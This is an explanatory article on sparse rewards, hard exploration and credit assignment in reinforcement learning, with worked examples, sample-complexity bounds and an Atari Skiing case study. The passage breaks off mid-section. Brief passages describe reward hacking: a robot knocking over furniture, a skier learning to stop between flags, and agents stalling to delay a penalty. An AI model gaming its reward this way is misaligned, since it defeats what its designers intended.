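# Sparse rewards and hard exploration in reinforcement learning

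## What a sparse reward is and why it stalls learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error, without being shown the right behaviour. It acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts itself to collect more reward in future. The method has produced champion-level Go programs and robots that walk and grasp, but it works only if the program finds rewards. A *sparse reward* is zero at almost every step. A task poses a *hard exploration* problem when undirected random actions almost never reach a reward. Marvin Minsky wrote about this "plateau problem" in 1961, and Sotirchos, Ajanović and Kober (2026) still call exploration under sparse rewards a fundamental challenge in *Search Inspired Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*.

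### The coffee-machine robot

*First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the difficulty with a household robot that has to find its way to a coffee machine and receives a reward only when it gets there. In this example, the robot's control program is the *agent*. The *state* is the situation at a given moment, such as where the robot stands and which doors are open. An *action* is a move the agent can make, such as a step in one of four directions. The *policy* is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state, usually by giving each action a probability. An *episode* is one attempt, which starts at the charging dock and ends when the robot reaches the machine or time runs out, and the *horizon* is the number of decisions in it, say 200.

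The agent tries to maximise the *return*, the total reward of an episode. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, the textbook that *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) calls the definitive reference in the field, write the return from step *t* onward as

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \cdots$$

Here $R_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows the action at step *t*, and the *discount* $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Suppose the robot receives a reward of 1 for reaching the machine and $\gamma$ is 0.99. If it arrives on its 20th action, its return is $0.99^{19}$, or about 0.83, and if it arrives on its 200th, its return is about 0.14. The discount therefore favours short routes. Without it, the return would be 1 whether the robot took 30 steps or reached the machine right at the 200-step limit, so the robot would have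 no incentive to arrive sooner. Sutton and Barto pose a puzzle about a maze robot that fails to improve under this kind of reward.

Every episode in which the robot fails to reach the machine has a return of zero, whether the robot stopped just short of it or spent all 200 steps turning in circles in the hall.

### Sparse, delayed and deceptive rewards

Sparsity depends on how much information the reward gives the agent about its choices, so counting zeros is a slightly crude way to define it. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats two reward rules as sparse. One gives a reward only at a goal state, where the episode ends. The other gives the same non-zero reward at every step, such as the −1 per step that textbooks often use for mazes. Under the second rule, a robot receives the same number whichever way it turns, so the reward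 gives no guidance until the robot has reached the goal at least once. A *dense reward* in the useful sense gives feedback at most steps, and the feedback varies with how well the agent is doing.

A reward is *delayed* when it comes well after the actions that earned it. Delay and sparsity often occur together, but either can occur without the other. In a standard exercise, an agent pushes a cart left and right to keep a hinged pole upright, and receives a reward of +1 for each step on which the pole has not fallen. This reward is not sparse, but walkinglabs' course notes *reward design* point out that the push that caused a fall may come dozens of steps before it.

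A *deceptive reward* is one whose short-term gains lead away from the best behaviour. An obvious way to help the coffee robot is to reward it for getting closer to the machine, but Ecoffet and colleagues warn that using straight-line distance can steer it into a dead end. Suppose the machine is 4 metres away, a wall blocks the path 1 metre short of it, and the only door is behind the robot. The reward at each step is the reduction in distance, in metres. Driving straight to the wall gives a total reward of 3, with no further gain possible there. Going through the door and round to the machine gives 4, because the rewards along any route add up to the starting distance minus the final distance. But that route begins with a run of negative rewards, and an agent that has never completed it has experienced only those losses. If future rewards are discounted heavily enough, stopping at the wall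 can even have the higher return, since the longer route's losses come early and its gains come late. In that case better exploration would not help, because stopping at the wall would be the better choice under the reward the agent was given.

### What the update rules do with zeros

Many learning algorithms belong to one of two families. Value-based methods estimate how much return each action will bring and then prefer the actions with the highest estimates. The classic example is Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989. It keeps a table with one entry $Q(s,a)$ for each state *s* and action *a*, and after every step it changes one entry:

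$$Q(S_t,A_t) \leftarrow Q(S_t,A_t) + \alpha\left[R_{t+1} + \gamma \max_a Q(S_{t+1},a) - Q(S_t,A_t)\right]$$

The step size $\alpha$ sets how far the entry moves. The bracket holds the gap between the old estimate and a better-informed one, made up of the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. Now let the table start at zero, as it commonly does, and let the robot take a step that earns nothing:

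$$0 + \alpha\,[\,0 + \gamma \cdot 0 - 0\,] = 0$$

The entry stays at zero, so the next update has the same inputs and the same result. After a million failed episodes, the table is unchanged. A neural network used in place of the table usually starts from small random numbers, which change during training. But each update is based only on the network's own estimates, which contain no information about how to reach the machine.

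The other family adjusts the policy directly. Let $\pi(a \mid s,\theta)$ be the probability that a policy with parameters $\theta$ (the weights of a neural network, for example) takes action *a* in state *s*. The basic policy-gradient method, Ronald Williams's REINFORCE, waits until the episode is over and then applies, for each step in it,

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, G_t \,\nabla \ln \pi(A_t \mid S_t,\theta)$$

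The gradient term is the direction of parameter change that makes the action just taken more likely. The return scales that change, so a return of zero leaves the parameters unchanged. Practitioners often subtract a baseline from the return, such as the average return so far, so that only better-than-usual episodes strengthen their actions. If every episode so far has failed, that average is also zero, so the update is still zero.

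Under the −1-per-step rule, starting the Q-values at zero makes a Q-learning agent explore. The first update gives $0 + \alpha[-1 + 0 - 0] = -\alpha$, so the action the robot has just tried looks worse than the ones it hasn't. It tries those next and ends up searching the house fairly systematically. Sutton and Barto call such starting values optimistic because they make every untested action look better than it is, so even an agent that always takes the best-looking action will explore. A policy-gradient agent gets no similar benefit, because all failed episodes run to the time limit and have the same return from any given step onward, so subtracting the average leaves zero again.

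The usual way to make a value-based agent explore is *epsilon-greedy* action selection. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimated value, but with a small probability $\epsilon$ it picks one at random. Sutton and Barto tested this rule on 2,000 randomly generated ten-lever slot machines, each played for 1,000 pulls. An agent that never explored found the best lever on only about a third of the machines, and its average reward levelled off at about 1 per pull, compared with a best possible of about 1.55. Agents with $\epsilon$ at 0.1 or 0.01 eventually did better because they kept testing levers that had given low rewards early on.

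Those levers give some reward on every pull. The coffee robot's table is full of zeros, so all its actions tie for best. If the agent breaks ties at random, every step is random regardless of $\epsilon$. On an open floor, 200 random unit steps typically leave a robot about 14 steps from where it began, so it is very unlikely to reach a machine 40 steps away. Breaking ties in a fixed order is even worse, because the agent repeats one action and departs from it only a fraction of the time. Sotirchos and colleagues make the general point that when the path to a reward is long and specific, epsilon-greedy with a small $\epsilon$ is unlikely to find it in reasonable time. The expected number of attempts can grow exponentially with the length of the path.

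Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2023) make the same distinction in *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*. They consider simple random exploration effective when rewards are dense but nearly hopeless when they are sparse, as in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. The same problem occurs in robotics. Ecoffet and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm with PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm, and rewarded it only for putting an object on one particular shelf. The arm received no reward in a billion frames of training.

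### Exploration and credit assignment

People often use "the sparse reward problem" to refer to two problems that are better kept separate. *Exploration* here means finding the first reward, and *credit assignment* means working out which earlier decisions produced it.

A slot machine with 1,000 levers poses only the exploration problem. One lever always gives a reward of 1, the others always give 0, and each episode is a single pull. An agent choosing at random needs 1,000 pulls on average to find the rewarding lever, and unless it remembers which levers it has tried, its failed pulls don't shorten the search. Once it gets the reward, the cause is clear because the episode had only one action. A single update raises that lever's estimated value above zero, and a greedy agent pulls it from then on.

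The pole and cart illustrate credit assignment on its own if the reward is −1 when the pole falls and zero at all other times. This reward is as sparse as the robot's, but the agent does not have to search for it, because an untrained controller drops the pole almost at once in every early episode. The difficulty is working out which push caused the fall. Q-learning first lowers the value of only the last push, which may have been a sensible attempt to save the pole. The value of the push before it stays at zero until both pushes in the last state before the fall have been tried and have failed. Until then, the max in the update picks the untried push, whose value is still zero.

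Extra exploration helps little with the pole, because the agent gets plenty of information about failure from the start. Before the first payout on the slot machine, a better rule for assigning credit is useless because there is no credit to assign.

The coffee robot has both problems, and the second begins when it first reaches the machine. Suppose $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.9$. Plain Q-learning, updating after each step, raises only the final entry, from 0 to 0.5. On a second trip along the same route, the entry before it rises to $0.5 \times 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.225$. On a 40-step route, the robot has to arrive 40 times before the first move out of the dock has any value, and for most of that time it is still leaving the dock at random. REINFORCE credits every action in the episode at once, whether or not it helped, so the turn through the kitchen door becomes more likely, but so does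 the pointless loop in the hall before it. The robot needs many more successes before the loop drops out. Aubret and colleagues describe both difficulties, the weak effect of a late reward on distant states and the uncertainty over which action was decisive.

### Why designers still choose sparse rewards

Designers still use sparse rewards, mainly because success is often easy to recognise and progress is hard to define. Anyone can check whether a cup is in the cupboard, but a dense reward for putting it there would, as Ecoffet and colleagues note, have to cover the low-level movements involved in opening the door, reaching for the cup and grasping it. For the coffee robot, the designer could replace the misleading straight-line distance with the distance along the shortest walkable route. But Aubret and colleagues observe that computing that route is the same as solving the navigation problem,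 so the designer would need the answer before training could start. Sometimes no dense reward is available. *Fill in the Blanks* (2025), a paper on speeding up Q-learning with a few demonstrations, uses an environment that reports only success or failure.

Another argument, this one in principle, is that rewarding only success represents the designer's goal more accurately. Sutton and Barto hold that the reward should convey what the agent should achieve, not how. Their example is chess, where an agent rewarded for capturing pieces may learn to capture them and lose the game. They would put hints about method in the agent's initial policy or initial value estimates, which the agent can revise with experience.

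Ecoffet and colleagues add that attempts at dense rewards are a common cause of *reward hacking*, in which an agent obtains high reward in a way the designer did not intend. They imagine the robot knocking over furniture or driving through a wall to reach the machine. This example separates dense from sparse rewards less clearly than they suggest, because a reward for arrival alone does not penalize knocking over furniture either, and with a discount it gives a slightly higher return if that route is shorter.

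Sutton and Barto also report a result that is in tension with their own advice. In experiments by Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis, Jonathan Sorg and Barto, agents with limited time, information or computing power sometimes came closer to the designer's goal when they pursued a different one. Sutton and Barto compare this to how animals evolved to choose food. Animals cannot measure nutritional value directly, so they inherited a taste for certain flavours, which worked well enough until the food supply changed.

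## The combination lock: how many attempts exploration requires

The 1,000-lever slot machine requires only one correct choice. When a reward depends on a sequence of actions, every extra step multiplies the number of possible sequences. Theorists study this growth with an artificial task called the *combination lock*. On the basic lock, random play needs exponentially many attempts, while a more careful learner needs very few. Small changes to the lock produce tasks that no learner can solve quickly.

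### Random play

The lock has *H* steps, and the agent chooses one of *A* actions at each. One action per step is correct and takes the agent to the next position. Any other action leaves it in a dead end for the rest of the episode. The agent receives a reward of 1 if it gets all *H* choices right, and nothing otherwise.

An agent that chooses at random opens the lock with probability $1/A^H$, so it needs $A^H$ episodes on average. With two actions and 20 steps, that is $2^{20}$, or about a million. With 100 steps it is $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$. At a thousand episodes a second, the shorter lock takes about 17 minutes and the longer one about $4 \times 10^{19}$ years.

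Epsilon-greedy can do even worse than random guessing. If the agent breaks ties in a fixed order and its default action is wrong at every step, then with two actions and $\epsilon = 0.1$ it takes the correct action only 5% of the time, and it needs about $10^{26}$ episodes to open the 20-step lock. Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, contrast a two-action lock with slot machines, where epsilon-greedy does learn, though more slowly than the best methods. On the lock, any method that does not adapt its exploration to what it has seen has to guess all *H* actions correctly in a single episode.

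### When the agent can see its progress

Now suppose the agent can tell which position it has reached and recognises the dead end. It can repeat the moves it knows to be correct, then try a new action at the first position where it doesn't know the answer. A wrong guess uses up the episode but rules out that action at that position, while a right guess lets the agent carry on to the next position in the same episode. There are at most $A-1$ wrong guesses at each position, so the agent opens the lock within $H(A-1)+1$ episodes, which is never more than $H \times A$. With two actions, that means at most 21 episodes for 20 steps and 101 for 100 steps.

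The contrast goes back at least to *Complexity Analysis of Real-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Koenig and Simmons, 1993). Earlier work had concluded that an agent with no initial knowledge would often need exponential time to find a goal unless its designer augmented the learning algorithm. Koenig and Simmons proved that a simple change to the task representation or the agent's starting values was enough to avoid exponential time. In their follow-up paper, *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, the change of representation is a penalty for every action.

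Optimistic starting values are enough to produce the frontier search on the lock. If every Q-learning entry starts at 1 and there is no discounting, a wrong action's entry drops below 1 after one try. A correct action's entry stays at 1 because the next position still has an entry of 1. A greedy agent therefore opens the lock within the same $H(A-1)+1$ episodes.

The per-step penalty works when the agent has to keep going until it reaches the goal. If a wrong action ended the episode, failing at once would incur a total penalty of 1, while opening the lock would incur *H*. The agent would then learn to fail as early as possible, unless the final reward made up the difference.

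*PC-PG* (2020) tests a harder version of the combination lock. The agent's first action sends it to one of two locks, and random play has a $10^{-H}$ chance of reaching a high reward. Each correct move carries a penalty of $1/H$, while moving to a dead state carries none, so the short-term rewards favour giving up. A PPO agent with an *exploration bonus*, an extra reward for reaching states that are new or poorly predicted, succeeded about half the time. The bonus got it past the penalties to the end of one lock, but an agent that gets there still has to remember to try the other.

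### When progress is invisible

Suppose instead that the agent sees nothing until the end of the episode, when it learns only whether the lock opened. Each failure rules out only one of the $A^H$ possible codes. If the code is random, any learner has at most an $n/A^H$ chance of finding it within *n* episodes. Keeping a list of failed codes only halves the average number of episodes needed. The difficulty comes from the missing observations, since the ordinary lock also shows whether it opened only once per episode.

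Seeing the current state does not help if it carries no information about whether the agent is heading toward the reward. Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019) illustrate this with a binary tree in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* At each level the agent goes left or right, every route ends at its own leaf, and one leaf gives a reward of 1. The agent always knows where it is and may even have a complete map of the tree, but a wrong turn looks just like a right one. It therefore has to check the leaves one by one, and their number doubles with each level.

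*When is Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Statistically Tractable?* (2023) uses a combination lock that hides the learner's progress. It assigns the observed states at random to a "good" chain and a "bad" chain, so the learner cannot tell from a single visit when it has slipped from one to the other. The only other clue is the reward at the last step, which appears with probability 1/2 or 3/4, and a single reward is not enough to determine which probability applies.

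### Optimism and visit counts

The frontier search works only if one trial is enough to judge an action. In most tasks, the same action can have different results, so the agent needs repeated trials and a rule for when to stop. *Reinforcement learning sample complexity analysis*, an online bibliography of the field, credits Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh (1998) with a polynomial guarantee for such tasks, meaning that the number of trials grows as a power of the task's size rather than exponentially. Ronen Brafman and Moshe Tennenholtz then got the same guarantee with a simpler rule, in which the agent maximises the observed reward plus an allowance for uncertainty.

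This rule is known as *optimism*. UCB-VI, an algorithm that Foster and Rakhlin analyse in detail, shows how it works. The agent counts how often it has taken action *a* in state *s* at step *h*, written $n_h(s,a)$, and estimates from its records how likely each next state is. It then adds a bonus to the value of every action:

$$b_h(s,a) = 2\sqrt{\frac{\log(2SAHT/\delta)}{n_h(s,a)}}$$

Here *S* is the number of states, *T* is the number of episodes and $\delta$ is the probability with which the guarantee may fail. The square root is there because the error of an average over *n* trials shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$. Before each episode, the agent works backwards from the last step to the first and computes

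$$\bar Q_h(s,a) = \min\Big\{1,\; r_h(s,a) + \sum_{s'} \hat P_h(s' \mid s,a)\,\max_{a'} \bar Q_{h+1}(s',a') + b_h(s,a)\Big\}$$

where $r_h$ is the immediate reward, $\hat P_h$ is the estimated probability of each next state, and 1 is the largest return possible. It then takes the action with the highest $\bar Q$ at every step. Because the calculation runs backwards, a bonus at step 80 raises the value of the actions that lead there from step 1, so the agent will carry out a long plan to reach something it has not tried.

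With high probability, every $\bar Q$ is at least as large as the true best value. If the agent's plan does as well as predicted, it is close to the best plan. If it does worse, part of the prediction was bonus, and the agent has visited the actions that carried that bonus, so their counts rise and their bonuses shrink. Only $S \times A \times H$ bonuses exist, so the agent's plans cannot keep doing worse than predicted for long. Posterior sampling is an alternative in which the agent acts on a randomly drawn hypothesis about the task instead of an optimistic one.

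Foster and Rakhlin prove that over *T* episodes UCB-VI falls short of the best policy by a total of order $HS\sqrt{AT}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. Reaching an average shortfall of $\varepsilon$ per episode therefore takes about $H^2S^2A/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. Their version of the lock has $H+2$ states, so for 100 steps and $\varepsilon = 0.5$ the bound is about 800 million episodes, compared with $10^{30}$ for random play. For 20 steps it is about 1.5 million, slightly more than random play needs. The bound is loose because it must also cover noisy tasks, and it improves on random play only over long horizons.

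### The fewest episodes any algorithm can need

Darwiche Domingues, Ménard and colleagues (2020), in *Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, proved a limit that applies to every algorithm. For any algorithm that reliably finds a near-best policy, there is a task on which

$$\mathbb{E}[\tau] \;\ge\; \frac{1}{3456}\,\frac{H^3 S A}{\varepsilon^2}\,\log\frac{1}{\delta}$$

The left side is the average number of episodes the algorithm plays before it stops and returns a policy. With probability at least $1-\delta$, that policy's expected return must be within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. *S*, *A* and *H* are again the numbers of states, actions and steps. Each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, so the return can be as high as *H*. Halving the permitted error quadruples the bound, and doubling the horizon multiplies it by eight.

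The proof uses an environment in which the agent starts in a waiting state, which it may leave at any time during roughly the first third of the episode. It then walks down a tree to a leaf of its choice and picks one of *A* actions there. The agent next moves at random to either a good state, which gives a reward of 1 per step late in the episode, or a bad state, which gives nothing. The two states are equally likely for every combination of departure time, leaf and action except one, which makes the good state slightly more likely.

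The tree has at least $S/4$ leaves, so there are about $H/3 \times S/4 \times A$ combinations, and each episode tests only one. The good state gives rewards for at least $H/3$ steps, so a bias of at most $6\varepsilon/H$ in the coin is enough to make the special combination worth $2\varepsilon$ more than the others. Distinguishing a coin with bias $x$ from a fair one takes on the order of $1/x^2$ flips, or $H^2/\varepsilon^2$ here, multiplied by $\log(1/\delta)$ for the required confidence. Multiplying the flips per combination by the number of combinations gives $H^3SA/\varepsilon^2$.

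Darwiche Domingues and colleagues prove this by comparing each of these tasks with a reference task in which every coin is fair. If an algorithm rarely tries some combination in the reference task, it would see almost the same data in the task where that combination is the special one, and it would return the wrong policy too often. The algorithm therefore has to test every combination.

The BPI-UCBVI algorithm matches the order of this bound. If the rules of the task are the same at every step, the right departure time no longer matters and $H^3$ becomes $H^2$. The bound also agrees with the best possible guarantee that Foster and Rakhlin report, a total shortfall of order $\sqrt{HSAT}$. They scale rewards so that the whole return is at most 1, which turns $H^3SA/\varepsilon^2$ into $HSA/\varepsilon^2$.

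### Why large state spaces bring back the exponential cost

A bound polynomial in *S* is useful only when *S* is small. A robot with a camera almost never receives exactly the same image twice, so nearly all its visit counts are 0 or 1 and almost every state looks new. Darwiche Domingues and colleagues show that once the number of states exceeds about $A^{H/3-2}$, the lower bound becomes exponential in *H*. The binary tree, with $2^H - 1$ states, is an example.

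The usual response is to generalise, so that the agent can apply what it learns in one state to similar ones. The agent describes each state by *d* numbers, its features, and predicts values from them. Du and colleagues proved that good features are not enough. Their proof uses the binary tree and gives every state a random vector of length 1 as its features. In high dimensions, two random vectors are almost at right angles, so their dot product is close to 0, while the dot product of a vector with itself is 1. If a linear predictor uses the vector of the one winning state at a level as its weights, it gives 1 for that state and nearly 0 for all the others, which is almost exactly right.

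So accurate weights exist, but the agent can find them only by finding the winning state, because the other states' features give no information about it. Achieving a prediction error of 0.1 on a 100-level tree takes features on the order of 10,000 numbers long, far fewer than the tree's $2^{100}$ states. Du and colleagues add that almost any choice of features makes this tree hard.

A similar result holds for agents that learn a policy directly. In its simplest form, a single feature equals +1 for "left" and −1 for "right", and the best policy consists of one sign per level. The feature can represent this policy perfectly, but the list of signs is the code of a combination lock. If an expert demonstrates the best policy, simple imitation needs only polynomially many examples, so the difficulty comes from discovering the code through rewards.

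For value prediction, Du and colleagues' argument depends on the small error in the features. Zheng Wen and Benjamin Van Roy had shown in 2013 that exact linear features are enough in a task with no randomness. *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions* (Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári, 2020) proved that they are not enough in general. In its task, only the rewards at the last step are random, but any reliable method needs a number of trials exponential in the smaller of *d* and *H*.

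In their construction, the same action is best in every state, and choosing it at the start is better than any other choice by at least a quarter of the maximum reward. But the number of actions is exponential in *d*, too many for the agent to try. The agent can also learn from the random reward at the last step, whose average depends slightly on which action is best. This effect shrinks by a constant factor with every step, so by the last step it is exponentially small, and the agent needs exponentially many samples to detect it through the noise.

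### What resets change

A *reset* restores a simulator to a state saved earlier. On the visible lock, this means the agent doesn't have to walk back to the frontier. With two actions, 100 steps and one wrong guess at every position, an agent that always starts from the beginning takes 5,150 steps in total. With resets, it needs at most 200, because it tries each action at most once from each saved position.

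Resets also remove much of the need to choose actions cleverly. An agent that saves its furthest position and acts randomly from there needs two tries per position on average, or about 200 for the whole lock, whereas random play from the start needs $10^{30}$ episodes. But the agent must know which saved position is further along, and in the binary tree it cannot. Du and colleagues prove that their bounds hold even for an agent that can jump to any state and knows all the transitions. The result of Weisz and colleagues also holds for an agent that can query a simulator at any state.

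Resets can help only partly or a great deal. The planning method of Kearns, Mansour and Ng (2002) uses a simulator to choose a near-best action. The amount of computation it needs does not depend on the number of states but is still exponential in the horizon. Resets help more on tasks with exact linear features where the best action is clearly better than the second best. For these tasks, Du and colleagues list a polynomial method for agents that can jump to any state, but in 2019 it was unknown whether one existed for agents that have to start from the beginning. Yuanhao Wang, Ruosong Wang and Sham Kakade proved an exponential lower bound for those agents in 2021, so the ability to reset makes an exponential difference on such tasks.

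### Why random exploration often works anyway

These bounds concern the worst task in a class, and practitioners often do well with exploration methods that perform badly in that worst case. Dann, Mansour and colleagues (2022), in *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, note that agents have learned Atari games and controlled real robots using only small random departures from their current policy. Epsilon-greedy is also more practical with neural networks because it only requires fitting a network to past data, whereas nobody knows how to run the theoretically sound methods efficiently. Foster and Rakhlin, who study deliberate exploration, say it is unclear how much it matters in practice.

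Dann and colleagues propose a measure of when random departures are enough, the *myopic exploration gap*. Take an agent whose current best guess is the policy $\pi$. For a task with a limited number of states, the gap is

$$\alpha = \max_{\pi',\,c \ge 1}\; \frac{V(\pi') - V(\pi)}{\sqrt{c}}$$

where $V$ is a policy's expected return and $\pi'$ is any alternative policy. The number *c* has to be large enough that neither $\pi$ nor $\pi'$ visits any state and action more than *c* times as often as the agent does while exploring. The gap is large if some better policy exists close to what the agent already does. That policy need not be the best one, because the agent can improve in stages. The number of episodes the agent spends on poor policies grows in proportion to $1/\alpha^2$, and Dann and colleagues prove that this dependence is unavoidable for epsilon-greedy.

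If the agent's default action in the lock is wrong at every step, the only better policy is the one that enters the full code. The gap $\alpha$ is then $(\epsilon/A)^{H/2}$, so $1/\alpha^2$ is $(A/\epsilon)^H$, which gives the same $10^{26}$ episodes as before for 20 steps.

Their other example is a grid that takes 13 moves to cross. With a reward only at the goal, a poor policy can have a gap of $\frac{1}{2}(\epsilon/A)^{13/2}$. They then place small rewards (breadcrumbs) every *B* steps along the shortest path. The agent has to change at most *B* actions to do better, and the gap is at least $\frac{1}{26}(\epsilon/A)^{B/2}$. With four actions ($A = 4$), $\epsilon = 0.1$ and a breadcrumb every three steps, $1/\alpha^2$, where $\alpha$ is the gap, falls from about $3 \times 10^{21}$ to at most 43 million. If the breadcrumbs are deceptive and lead to the wrong corner, the agent learns to collect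 them all, and its gap is then as small as with no breadcrumbs.

The gap also depends on how the environment responds to actions. If all actions lead to nearly the same next states, an agent sees most of the reachable states whatever it does, so random exploration needs few extra attempts.

*Potential-based shaping* gives each state a score and adds a reward for moving to a state with a higher score, with an equal deduction for moving back. If these rewards and deductions cancel over the episode, every policy keeps its original return, so the gap does not change in a task with a limited number of states. Dann and colleagues, who consider this case, attribute shaping's practical success to its interaction with the agent's starting values, which Koenig and Simmons also used.

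The myopic exploration gap is hard to compute exactly for a real task. *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023) takes a more empirical approach. Cassidy Laidlaw, Stuart Russell and Anca Dragan worked out the full structure of 155 deterministic tasks from common benchmarks and compared theoretical predictions with how standard algorithms performed. Earlier bounds predicted the algorithms' success poorly. A better predictor was whether the action that looks best when all later actions are random is also the best action overall.

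Their *effective horizon* generalises this. Suppose an agent tries every sequence of *k* actions and finishes each one *m* times with random play to find the best first action. The effective horizon is the smallest value of $k + \log_A m$ that reliably identifies the right action, so the number of episodes needed for each decision grows like *A* to that power. A task can last thousands of steps and still have a short effective horizon if random play after a good action earns noticeably more reward than random play after a bad one.

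On the lock, the correct first action looks better under random play because a wrong one can never lead to a reward. But random play after the correct action reaches the reward with probability only $1/A^{H-1}$, so detecting the difference takes about $A^{H-1}$ random continuations. Looking further ahead reduces *m* by the same factor by which it increases the number of sequences, so the effective horizon stays at about *H*. Across the 155 tasks, bounds based on this measure matched the performance of PPO and of DQN, a neural-network version of Q-learning, better than earlier bounds did. They also predicted the effects of reward shaping and of exploring with a pretrained policy instead of a random one.

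## Atari Skiing: assigning credit when the penalty comes at the end

The combination lock is hard because the agent almost never finds the reward. In Skiing, an Atari 2600 game, the agent gets feedback in every run, but most of it comes at the finish, and the agent has to work out which of several hundred earlier decisions caused it.

### How the game scores a run

The player steers a skier down a slope and has to pass between pairs of flags called gates. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) lists Skiing as a benchmark for delayed rewards and says it gives no reward until the skier reaches the bottom. *Convergent and Efficient Deep Q Network Algorithm* (2021) gives a more exact description, in which the agent receives a small negative reward at every step for the time that has passed and, at the finish, a penalty of five seconds for each missed gate.

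The console shows 60 frames a second, and agents usually make one decision every four frames. A near-optimal run takes about 500 decisions, or 33 seconds. A random run takes about 1,300 decisions, and one in which the skier slows down a lot takes about 4,500. The best possible score is reportedly −3,272, which suggests that the game counts time in hundredths of a second. On that scale, each decision subtracts about 6.7 points and each missed gate subtracts 500. An average human player scores −4,337, while random play scores about −17,100. About 8,700 of the points lost in random play come from time, and the rest correspond to about 17 missed gates.

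Random play reaches the finish, and some runs miss fewer gates than others, so the agent can compare better and worse runs from the start of training.

### Discounting over a long delay

A penalty that arrives *n* decisions from now counts for only $\gamma^n$ of its size. Over long delays, small differences in the discount matter a great deal:

| Discount $\gamma$ | After 100 decisions | After 500 | After 1,000 |
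|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.37 | 0.007 | 0.00004 |
| 0.998 | 0.82 | 0.37 | 0.14 |
| 0.9998 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| 0.9999 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

Many Atari agents use a discount factor of 0.99, which reduces a 500-point penalty 500 decisions away to about 3.3 points, or half of what the agent loses for the time one decision takes.

A low discount also gives the agent a reason to stall, as *Convergent and Efficient Deep Q Network Algorithm* points out. Let *c* be the time cost of a decision and *P* the total penalty waiting at the finish. If the skier finishes after *n* decisions, the discounted cost of the run is

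$$\frac{c}{1-\gamma} + \gamma^n\left(P - \frac{c}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

When *P* is larger than $c/(1-\gamma)$, the bracket is positive and the cost falls as *n* grows, so the agent does best by delaying the finish as long as it can. With *c* at 6.7 points and a discount of 0.99, the threshold is about 670 points, which two missed gates exceed. At a discount of 0.998, exceeding the threshold takes seven missed gates. At 0.9998, the threshold is about 33,000 points, far more than the roughly 8,500 that random play incurs. Stalling also lengthens the run, which puts early decisions even further from the penalty.

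Another common setting is to clip every reward to between −1 and 1, which many Atari agents do so that the same program can learn games with very different scores. In Skiing, this removes the problem the agent is supposed to solve. A clipped agent receives −1 for each decision and the same −1 for a final penalty of several thousand points, so it still has a reason to go fast but no longer has one to pass through the gates.

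### Passing the penalty back

Raising the discount makes the late penalty matter, but the agent still has to connect it to the decisions that caused it. One-step value updates do this slowly because each update moves information back by only one decision. This is why the coffee robot had to complete a 40-step route 40 times before its first move had any value. A 500-decision ski run needs 500 such updates in the right order. Agents can speed this up by storing past runs and replaying them, but each update still relies on the estimate for the next decision, which may be out of date.

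One way to train a neural network is to minimise the squared differences between the value estimates of neighbouring states, but this is slow over long chains. *Convergent and Efficient Deep Q Network Algorithm* shows that for a chain of *N* states, the condition number of this problem, which governs how slowly gradient descent converges, grows as $N^2$. Doubling the chain's length therefore makes training take roughly four times as long. DQN avoids this slowdown by training towards a frozen copy of its own estimates, but it can become unstable. The paper's C-DQN algorithm computes both the squared-difference error and DQN's error, and trains on the larger one.

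In Skiing, C-DQN averaged −3,697 over three runs, better than the human score. DQN averaged −29,751 with the same settings, including a discount of about 0.9998, so a high discount was not enough by itself. C-DQN also beat the −4,203 of Agent57, a much larger DeepMind system, using less than 0.1% of the computation. The comparison is not quite fair, because the method for setting C-DQN's discount was tuned to suit this game, whereas Agent57 adjusts its discount automatically.

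The alternative is to use the return of the whole run, as REINFORCE does. The final penalty then affects the update to every decision after just one run, but so does everything else that happened in that run. Suppose a course has 20 gates, and an untrained skier misses each one independently with probability 1/2. Each gate contributes a variance of $500^2 \times \tfrac{1}{4} = 62{,}500$ to the final penalty, and all 20 contribute 1,250,000, a standard deviation of about 1,100 points.

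Now suppose that steering left at the start raises the chance of passing the first gate by 5 percentage points, an average gain of 25 points. The agent compares *n*/2 runs in which it steered left with *n*/2 in which it did not. The difference between the two averages has a standard error of $\sqrt{4\sigma^2/n}$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a single run. To bring this down to half the size of the effect, the agent needs

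$$n = \frac{4 \times 1{,}250{,}000}{12.5^2} = 32{,}000$$

runs. If the game charged each penalty at its gate, the agent could ignore the other 19 gates, and 1,600 runs would be enough. Adding the penalties together makes learning 20 times slower, the same factor as the number of gates.

A designer could try to avoid the delay before the penalty by rewarding the skier along the way. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) describes adding a reward based on the skier's horizontal distance to the next two flags. The agent learned to stop between them, so the experimenters had to add another reward for speed.

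### Learning which moments matter

Raposo, Ritter and colleagues (2021), in *Synthetic Returns for Long-Term Credit Assignment*, left the game's reward alone and trained a network to predict it from earlier moments in the episode. Their model of the reward at time *t* is

$$r_t \approx g(s_t)\sum_{k<t} c(s_k) + b(s_t)$$

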